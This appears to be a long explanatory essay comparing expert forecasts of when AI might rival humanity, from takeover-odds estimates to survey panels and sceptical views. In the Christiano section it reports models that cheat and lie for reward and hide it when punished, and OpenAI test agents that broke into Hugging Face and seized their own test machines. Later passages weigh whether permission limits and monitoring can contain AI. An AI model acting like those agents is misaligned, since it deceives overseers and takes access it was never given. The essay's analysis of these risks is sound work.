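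In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Patel described superintelligence as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. That figure concerns only what AI could do. Christiano put the chance that humans would actually lose control within the year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went at full speed without precautions that slowed them down.

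His best-known figure, a "coin flip", is roughly the chance of a takeover if companies build advanced AI as quickly and easily as they can, whenever it arrives. If the same odds applied to superintelligence that arrived within the year, and any takeover followed quickly, the chance of a takeover that year would be half the one-in-three chance of superintelligence arriving, or about 17%. That fits his "significantly more than 10%", though he did not present this calculation.

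Christiano expects the capability soon because AI is automating AI research, which gives companies both more researchers and better ones. He thinks ten years of progress could happen in one. He changed his mind about the speed after AI became much better at research tasks in mathematics and computer science and METR reported on Anthropic. He stresses that progress appears to have doubled despite limited computing power and ideas becoming harder to find. Anyone who expects those limits to prevent an acceleration has to explain why they have not already done so.

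The shift carries some weight because Christiano has long argued that progress would be gradual. He now expects the gradual process itself to go very fast. He said his most obvious forecasting error was expecting slower progress than occurred.

Christiano has separate reasons for expecting a takeover attempt. Companies train AI by rewarding high scores, and the resulting models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to hide it better. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and also took control of the computers running their own test. Christiano thinks this followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would. But the agents did not see humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

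Mowshowitz agrees that such an incident could grow until nobody could reverse it, but he suspects that many people doubt this step. He says it might stop early because an AI that had secured its reward might not want more control, or might decide that trying for it was too risky. People might also notice before the damage became permanent. Christiano could therefore be right about the arrival of superintelligence but wrong about a takeover. The reverse, a takeover by AI much weaker than he expects, seems less likely but possible.

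### What the companies expect

Leaders of AI companies also give early dates. In May 2026, Clark wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 455*, that there was at least a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought somebody might demonstrate it with a smaller model within a year or two, before it happened with the most advanced systems, which cost far more and take many skilled people to build.

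Clark drew on public tests of the tasks that make up AI research:

- CORE-Bench tests whether AI can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.
- Anthropic asks its models to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.
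- PostTrainBench tests whether AI can turn small raw models into useful ones. In April 2026 the best systems scored 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human researchers had made.

He concluded that AI could automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but he was less sure about research. He did not think that AI could yet invent radically new ideas. As weak evidence against his own forecast, he mentioned that in the ten years since AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, surprised Go players with a famous move, nothing more impressive had replaced it as an example of machine insight. (AI mathematics advanced a great deal in the months after he wrote.)

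But Clark argued that AI might not need radical ideas to build its successors. Much of the field's progress comes from making a system larger, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. An uncreative AI could do this too, though it would improve more slowly than one with original ideas. His milestone is therefore easier to reach in one respect than the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher, which must match the research taste of the best human, so a company could have an AI that builds its own successor and still want its best human researchers.

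Anthropic's Dario Amodei talks about a "country of geniuses in a data centre", a large population of AI systems that each work at the level of an outstanding expert. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, in February 2026 Amodei gave this a 90% chance within ten years and expected it within a few years, possibly in 2026. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged unlikely. In September Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", a claim that gives no date for the result.

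OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and said that month in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. The same post gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. That date is not a median forecast, because a company can set a target that it has less than an even chance of meeting.

These companies profit if investors, customers and recruits believe that powerful AI is close, which is a reason to treat their forecasts carefully. That reason has grown stronger since Anthropic filed for a share offering, as Mowshowitz's *AI #192* reports. Anthropic has also spent more cautiously than Amodei's forecasts would suggest. Mowshowitz finds this understandable, because a company that grows tenfold a year can go bankrupt if it buys too much computing power too early. Still, it means Anthropic had not risked its survival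 on the earliest dates being right.

The commercial motive does not explain everything the companies say. Amodei has called for the industry to slow down, and Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes a second essay in which Amodei set out what AI laws should require, even though new laws could cost Anthropic money. Its employees also see unreleased models that independent forecasters do not, so the AI Futures Project gives their predictions a little weight. If nobody inside the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt the date, so the fact that some of them do expect one is some evidence for it.

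### A dissent about 2027

Mowshowitz shares most of these people's worries and thinks it is a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no real chance. But he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at "under 50%", though not far under. If nobody slows development and nothing close to one exists by the end of 2028, he will be surprised but not shocked. He thinks some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility.

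He mainly objects to how people reacted to METR's report. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and public trends were consistent with this. He had expected METR to find about what it found, so he changed his forecast only slightly. He argues that anyone whose forecast jumped in November should have changed it earlier in the year.

The AI Futures Project can reasonably answer that its members had discounted the companies' statements because employees might exaggerate, and that METR then gave them an outside estimate. That estimate justifies some change, but how much depends on how independent it was, since METR worked from Anthropic's data. Mowshowitz had trusted the companies earlier and so had less to correct. The two sides ended up fairly close, with the forecasters putting the chance for 2027 somewhat above half and Mowshowitz putting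 it somewhat below.

Mowshowitz also points out that small differences in the rate of exponential growth change the predicted date a lot. In Kokotajlo's uplift calculation, for example, a doubling time of four months gives an automated coder in January 2028, while six months gives about October 2028. Nobody can yet measure the doubling time that precisely. Mowshowitz therefore wants people to prepare for superintelligence in 2027 and to have a second plan in case it takes longer.

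## The view that it will take about a decade

People who expect a rival to humanity in the mid-2030s mostly think that today's methods will lead to one. Unlike Byrnes, they don't think a new idea is needed, and they don't think that automating AI research alone will determine the date. They see several problems that look solvable but will take time. AI doesn't learn from its own work, fails too often on long jobs, is bad at judging which research questions matter, and has no industry of its own. They allow roughly ten years to solve all of these.

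Demis Hassabis and Dwarkesh Patel, two of the best-known people to hold this view, moved their forecasts earlier during 2026. Patel still accepts the view's main premise, which is about learning, but he no longer thinks it implies a ten-year timeline.

### What a worker learns in six months

Suppose a new bookkeeper knows accounting but not the company she has joined. Six months later she knows that one supplier always bills twice in December, that her manager wants bad news first, and that a certain kind of wrong total usually means somebody pasted a column in the wrong place. She has made mistakes, worked out why, and stopped making them. She never wrote most of this down, and she couldn't put some of it into words.

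A language model would start the same job knowing far more accounting than she does. But its weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it learned in training, normally stay fixed once training ends, even after 180 days on the job. What it finds out about the company is stored only in the text it reads while working, and without that text it knows no more about the company than it did on the first day. It lacks what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training.

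Patel made this a popular argument for later dates in June 2025. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he called the gap a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within the next few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. Patel was answering people who thought existing models would transform the economy even if AI progress stopped. Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes Patel's reply that big companies had changed so little because it was "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor" out of the models, not because their managers were stodgy.

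The simplest workaround is to let the model reread its own history. A modern model can take in hundreds of pages at once, but Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that assistants still lose track of important details in long conversations. The model can also keep notes and consult them later. Notes work well for facts, such as which supplier bills twice, but badly for skills, just as reading a good editor's notes doesn't make someone a good editor.

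Developers can also train skills into the model before it starts work. By late 2025 a whole industry was creating practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) took this as a sign that human-level AI was not close. He argued that this preparation would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, and that otherwise developers would have to prepare them for every skill in advance. *What are we scaling?* (2025), a summary of the essay, gives his estimate that human-level continual learning will take another five to ten years.

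His argument has a gap. A company might teach its models Excel because customers will pay for it this year, whatever its researchers expect to happen next year. AI research could also be one of the skills that developers train in advance, and a model with fixed weights might then help to find the learning method it lacks. Patel came to a similar view a year later.

Another workaround is to keep retraining the model on what its copies do at work. In the scenario *AI 2027*, developers update an AI's weights every day. This could work better than human learning if done well, because every copy could benefit from what one copy learned. But training on new tasks can damage old skills. Current methods also need many examples to teach what a person can learn from a few, as the bookkeeper did after seeing the double bill once or twice.

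People at Anthropic have been more hopeful. Transformer quotes Amodei as citing "some evidence" on the question in August 2025, and gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution during 2026. But in April 2026, Hassabis still listed continual learning and memory among the unsolved problems. In late November, Patel said that GPT-6 could solve famous mathematical problems but "can't be my video editor".

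The gap has probably narrowed most in software, where an agent can now finish a very large project before it forgets anything. That helps much less in jobs like bookkeeping or editing, where a worker's value comes from months of getting to know particular people and what they want.

### Reliability over long tasks

Small error rates add up over a long job. If an AI gets each step of a 20-step job right 90% of the time and doesn't catch its own mistakes, it will complete the whole job correctly only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time.

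Redwood Research's 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* shows how much the required success rate matters. Its author expected that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI would succeed half the time at work that would take a person years or even decades. At 90% reliability, he expected the limit to be hours or days. The longer figure is relevant to a programmer who can test the result and run the AI again after a failure, while the shorter one applies when the job must be done right the first time.

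The last few percentage points are also hard to forecast. Lee, in his conversation with Cotra, recalls that Waymo's driving software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, so it seemed possible to extrapolate to 99.99%, but the date it would reach that level proved very hard to predict.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving software, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. He thought AI agents lacked continual learning and couldn't use computers well enough, and that such problems would take that long to work through. He sounded different a year later. In a post reported by Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he described tasks that once took experienced professionals years and now took weeks. He wrote that a "small sliver" of professionals felt "the vertigo of the curve going vertical",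 though most still saw only a modest benefit. These remarks don't set a new date for AGI, and a modest benefit is what someone with a ten-year forecast would expect most people to see.

### What the ten years refer to

In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

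Alexander thinks AI is already clever enough in one sense, since it can answer questions in quantum physics that are harder than most office work. Its remaining faults are that it gets confused, makes things up, shows little initiative and doesn't understand its situation. If these faults shrink as fast as time horizons grow, AGI arrives near the early end of his range, or sooner if AI speeds up its own development. His later dates allow for the possibility that memory might need more than notes, chips might run short, or AI might improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where there is less to learn from.

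None of these dates is for a rival. Alexander estimates separately how long various later developments would take after AGI:

| Time from AGI until... | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance it is under | 75% chance it is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No estimate |
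| AI with its own laboratories and factories could make a century of technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander's "50% by 2034" is his median for AGI. Adding his median of ten years for the last row gives about 2044 for a robotic rival, though this is a rough figure because medians don't strictly add up. He also expects AI to overtake the geniuses before ordinary offices have finished adopting it. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, and he allows ten years for AI, partly because of regulation.

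Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and prefers Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher has since moved from about 2030 to 2027. If Alexander still defers to Lifland, his own date is now earlier than 2034.

Cotra's ten-year forecast is for a harder milestone, self-sufficient AI, and she added that it "very well could happen sooner". The day after METR published its report, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A superintelligence could still depend on people to run its power stations, so this is not a new forecast for self-sufficiency. But she thinks a superintelligence might invent a quicker route to self-sufficiency than building humanoid robots, so an earlier date for superintelligence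 should probably bring forward the date for self-sufficiency too.

Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses AGI in its usual sense, not Alexander's. His proposed test, described in Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026), is to train an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, and in October he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029, so he had left the ten-year view before METR reported. News outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures. He admits choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his tone may have changed more than his estimate.

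### Greenblatt's test of an early forecast

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 had about a 6% chance of coming true. He took the phrase to mean AI that could carry out AI research with virtually no human help, do most other scientific work that people can do remotely, and do the vast majority of remote office jobs. He thought AI at least this capable was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

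Greenblatt then worked backward from March 2027 to see what would have to happen first. Research engineers would need to work 1.8 times as fast with AI by March 2026, almost 3 times as fast by June and 5 times by September. By December, AI would have to take over their work. METR's trend implied much slower progress, with AI completing 16-hour tasks half the time at the end of 2026. Those were tidy benchmark tasks, which he thought were easier than real work inside an AI company. Anthropic could still be right if a breakthrough changed the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that large happened roughly once a decade.

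Progress in 2026 was faster than this trend suggested. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, not far below the 1.8 that Greenblatt had set for March. Anthropic's employees then reported that the new model made them four times more productive. Greenblatt responded in the title of a post, listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that he "would radically shorten" his timelines if this were true.

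Greenblatt had said in advance what evidence would change his mind, but people still disagree about whether it has arrived. METR's finding, as Mowshowitz summarises it, that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that the evidence may have arrived. But Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the employees' figures are far too high. Greenblatt's 6% figure is a year old and predates all of this, so it can't be assumed to be his current view.

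### Why Patel changed his mind

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

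Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, OpenAI was claiming that one of its models had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence that AI could "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel accepts much of this but replies that AI solved the problem without those abilities.

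He thinks they matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a proof that teaches them nothing has limited value. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, and it can measure that, for example by checking how well a model predicts text that wasn't in its training data. An AI that tried thousands of ideas and kept the ones that improved the score would be very useful, even with mediocre judgement.

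The same approach could apply to learning. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, since people do this much faster than AIs. AI systems doing research could then search for a design that can learn on the job, even if they can't do so themselves. Patel expects such systems to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. If he is right, the lack of continual learning in today's models would no longer add ten years to the forecast.

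One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is in choosing the measure. A model can raise its score without gaining the ability the score was meant to measure, and turning a vague goal into a good test takes a lot of data. Patel answered with a study he had paid for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the better data came mainly from improved filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without being experts in anything else. This answers the objection well for the first stage of training, in which models learn from huge amounts of text, but less well for teaching a model to be a bookkeeper, which requires someone who knows what good bookkeeping looks like.

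Tadepalli also points out that METR's report was about how fast AI research was going, while many people who forecast later dates expect the delay to come afterward, when a superhuman AI researcher needs data from other fields to become good at everything else. Anyone who held the ten-year view for that reason had little cause to abandon it on 5 November. The report matters much more to people who expected AI research itself to be hard to automate. Even for them it doesn't settle the question, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations.

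However, an AI might not need to be good at everything to rival humanity. Christiano argues in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview, that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling it. If he is right, slow progress at ordinary jobs is a poor guide to when a rival will arrive, because an AI could be dangerous at hacking and weapons research long before anyone would trust it with work such as accounting.

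At the end of November, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still held a later date. Debating Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave 2040 as his median for full automation. He put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software within three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. But he also predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If the games include ones the AI has never seen, beating them would be real progress on Patel's own test of learning, but Erdil would still expect full automation to take more than a decade.

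## The view that it will take several decades or never happen

People who expect machines to rival humanity only after several decades, if ever, have different reasons. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think language models are the wrong kind of machine to do it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even very capable AI will take decades to change the world, and that people can stay in charge of it meanwhile. Timothy B. Lee thinks machines will need people for physical work long after they can do without human thinking. These arguments don't depend on each other, so a breakthrough that proved LeCun wrong might not change Lee's forecast.

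### Whether language models are the wrong kind of AI

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025 to build an alternative to language models. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported that he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*).

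LeCun says large language models lack an understanding of the physical world, a lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. Someone carrying a full cup across a room can imagine what will happen if she tilts it. LeCun calls this ability to predict the results of actions a world model, and he doubts that a machine can learn one from text. He points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model.

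LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed another design, which would learn largely by watching the world, for example on video. A program can't predict every pixel in a video of a glass falling off a table, because nobody can foresee where each splinter will land. LeCun's design would reduce the scene to an abstract description and predict only the next description, in which the glass is broken. To plan, it would predict the results of several actions in the same way and choose the action with the best predicted result.

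The comparison with a child is weaker than it looks, because people blind from birth take in far less data and become just as intelligent. LeCun has underestimated what models can learn from text. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves the object on top of it. About a year later, language models were answering such questions correctly. He has also argued that a model's mistakes must pile up because it writes one word at a time, but newer models catch many of their own mistakes, as they must to write long mathematical proofs.

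His favourite examples suggest a harder test. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table the first time they're asked. If a system built on a language model could learn new physical tasks that quickly, that would be strong evidence against his view.

Even if LeCun and Byrnes are right about language models, another method could produce human-level AI in the 2030s. In October 2024, LeCun said it would take years, if not a decade, to get his own design working. For human-level AI to take several decades, the alternative to language models would also have to be hard to find or slow to build.

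Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, objects mainly that language models are unreliable. In June 2025 he pointed out that a model could recite the rules of chess and then make an illegal move. An ordinary chess program doesn't do this, because it keeps an exact record of the board and checks every move against the rules. Marcus thinks language models lack anything this dependable and therefore fail unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. He wants "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit facts and rules.

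AI companies' models now write and run ordinary programs to do calculations and check answers, which Marcus sees as vindicating his position. But this also weakens the case for a late date, because if explicit rules are what AI lacks, companies have already begun to add them.

Marcus has said unusually clearly what would prove him wrong. Around the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had worked on AI policy at OpenAI. Marcus loses if, by the end of 2027, AI can do at least eight of these ten things:

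- follow a new film and answer questions about it without making anything up
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without obvious fabrications
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check
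- write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help
- write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, on the same terms
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, also on the same terms

The first seven tasks mostly test reliability and learning. AI needs to complete eight to win, so it must also manage at least one of the prize-worthy feats. If Erdil is right that AI will soon beat any game on Steam, it may also be close to completing the video-game task. But the bet is a poor test of whether machines are close to rivaling humanity, because an AI that couldn't write a great novel might still be able to design its own successor. Marcus could therefore win the bet even if machines had taken over AI research.

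### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor place AI's transformative effects decades away. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to spread through society at a similar pace, as a tool that people control. This is their median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it. They don't claim that AI will stop improving.

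*AI as Normal Technology* separates three stages that other forecasters often combine. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, and adoption is the decision to use it. People then have to reorganise their work around the product. Narayanan, in slides of the same title, traces one case from language models to AI code editors, then to individuals who use them to make simple apps, and finally to highly personalised software.

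Each stage can take years. A model that does well on tests may not make a useful product, and Naam's data on AI at work are consistent with this. Some products also improve only through use. A driverless-car company discovers many rare dangers on real roads, but it can't safely deploy thousands of cars until they can handle those dangers.

Organisations can be slower still. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory floor around the flow of work and retrained their workers. This took about forty years. A faster motor wouldn't have shortened the process much, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a cleverer AI won't greatly speed up the changes organisations need to make now.

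Narayanan and Kapoor think these delays leave time to keep AI under control. They distinguish what AI can do from its power to change the world around it. A brilliant accountant who can't sign cheques can't empty the company's bank account. Companies can likewise limit an AI's permissions, monitor it and require human approval for important actions, and they have commercial reasons to do so. In the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe, controlling AI makes up a growing share of people's work. They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

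The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence against part of this account. OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had given them, so limits on permissions protect people only if AI can't break through them. But the agents didn't take over anything like a country, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can hold even if some safeguards fail, as long as people notice the failures and repair them before the damage becomes permanent.

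A more basic objection is that AI companies can adopt their own tools immediately. They don't have to win over customers or wait for other industries to reorganise, and they already employ the experts needed to check the work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the sequence that believers in a fast takeoff expect. AI first automates coding and AI research, where results are relatively easy to check. It then creates its own training data and finds a way to learn as efficiently as people do. It could then quickly master other fields, and the whole process might take less than a year. But efficient learning will probably need new methods, according to Transformer, so LeCun's argument has some force even here.

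Scott Alexander criticised the normal-technology view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The 2026 post *ai is not normal technology* makes some of the same points with newer evidence. Its author also suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular because people want it to be true, and admits to wanting that too. The suspicion may be correct, but it isn't evidence against the essay.

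In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan argued that the framework holds "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He said people should take that possibility seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In September, Anthropic published a chart that showed AI doing more and more of its research, and some people read it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan replied that this skips several steps:

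1. People can delegate a task to AI without fully automating it.
2. Automating the tasks doesn't automate the whole process, because people still do the work between tasks that nobody can easily specify.
3. An automated process may produce more work without faster progress.
4. Faster progress may not become a loop in which AI keeps improving itself.
5. Even such a loop may not lead to an intelligence explosion, because the limits may lie outside AI research.

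His main precedent is software. Many teams now let AI write nearly all their code and release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are much better off. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed. If researchers everywhere rely on similar AI models, their ideas may become more alike, which could worsen the slowdown.

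METR's November report casts doubt on the third step. If AI caused most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, automation there has already sped up progress. Narayanan's note, written more than a month before the report came out, contains a possible answer. He thinks people can recognise true progress only in hindsight, so a company may improve whatever it can measure instead. That would weaken METR's conclusion without refuting it, and the fourth and fifth steps would still be unresolved.

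Narayanan does not rule out people losing control of AI. He writes that fully closed-loop self-improvement could upset the balance between people and AI, and he considers it a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. His hope that people will keep control therefore depends partly on their choosing to stay involved.

It is also hard to say what would prove the normal-technology view wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) found it strange that more people accepted their view after being disappointed by GPT-5. Since the thesis is about how societies absorb technology, the quality of one model, good or bad, is little evidence either way. A better test would be whether companies begin to give AI important powers without oversight, or whether AI starts to take them.

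Tadepalli first responded to the November evidence with an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but by 22 November he had become less comfortable with that position. He suspects that extra computing power for experiments helped cause the acceleration. He also finds it plausible that AI will get stuck on "fuzzy" tasks after it has mastered AI research, though he says he hasn't thought about this enough to argue the case. These are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, but they fit a date in the early 2030s as well as one in the 2060s.

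### Machines that still need people

Lee's median forecast for self-sufficient AI is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it arrives within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never does. Lee expects most of the delay to come from robotics, including the dexterity problem that the roboticist Rodney Brooks has stressed. Lee also expects delay for another reason, which better robots alone wouldn't remove.

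In his conversation with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that the textbooks leave out, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Other industries depend on similar knowledge, and a self-sufficient AI would need a great deal of it.

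Cotra expects companies to train AI on much of this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. She also thinks a more intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee questions whether automation would be so profitable, because if a chip factory ran no faster without its workers, the owner would save only their wages. Cotra answers that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can easily supply, so there will be strong pressure to build more factories. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but says the shortage of experts may be what makes them hard to build.

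Cotra's point about trial and error seems the stronger of her two, because it doesn't require anyone to record every trick in advance. But it assumes that AI can learn quickly from a few attempts, an ability Patel found missing in today's models.

Lee gives some chance to "never" because machines may never match the human body. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. A cut finger heals, and steel and plastic may never do anything similar at a reasonable cost. Lee doesn't hold this view strongly, and thinks enough intelligent AI would probably find a solution, although it might require a new technology that takes decades to develop. Cotra thinks a superintelligence might find a quicker route, which could involve tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

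METR measured research at an AI company, not the running of mines or chip factories, so its report has little direct bearing on this argument. Lee would change his mind if manufacturers rapidly began producing large numbers of humanoid robots, even clumsy ones, especially if the robots were cheap and reliable.

### A panel's date of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the views of a much larger group. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute surveyed AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. It also asked members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Its definition of AGI is demanding:

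- The system must be on sale.
- It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- Within each occupation, it must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median answer was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it did. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

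These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not reach agreement this century. Combining the experts' median answers to both questions gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%), a 50% chance by about 2057, and a 60% chance by 2065. This estimate is rough because the medians come from separate questions, but it shows that "experts expect AGI by 2050" slightly overstates what they said.

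The definition also makes the predicted date later. A single occupation that AI hadn't mastered would delay AGI, even if AI already surpassed everyone at programming, hacking and weapons research. A secret model wouldn't count, nor would one that cost six times as much as a person, although either might be dangerous. But the definition doesn't cover physical work, so a system could meet it and still depend on people to run its power stations. A rival to humanity could therefore appear well before or well after the panel's AGI.

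A separate survey shows how much the wording of a question affects forecasts. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a survey of 1,580 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median forecast was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for machines that could automate every occupation. The 56-year gap is hard to understand because occupations consist of tasks, and the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain it. They also thought that staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

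The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also estimated how much AI would matter by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that it would be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, which Narayanan and Kapoor would call a normal technology. They gave a 24% chance that it would matter as much as agriculture and an 11% chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. So even among people whose median date for AGI is 2050, many take seriously the possibility of much larger changes before then.

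*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime, threats to democracy and government restrictions on AI models. The AGI forecasts predate METR's report by about six months. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that both superforecasters and AI experts had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred.

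## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 depend heavily on METR's finding, published on 5 November 2026, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. The evidence for faster progress is fairly good, but the evidence that AI caused it is harder to judge because so little of it is public.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

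METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, staff surveys, counts of code, and records of spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic refused a few requests. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment for this kind of work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

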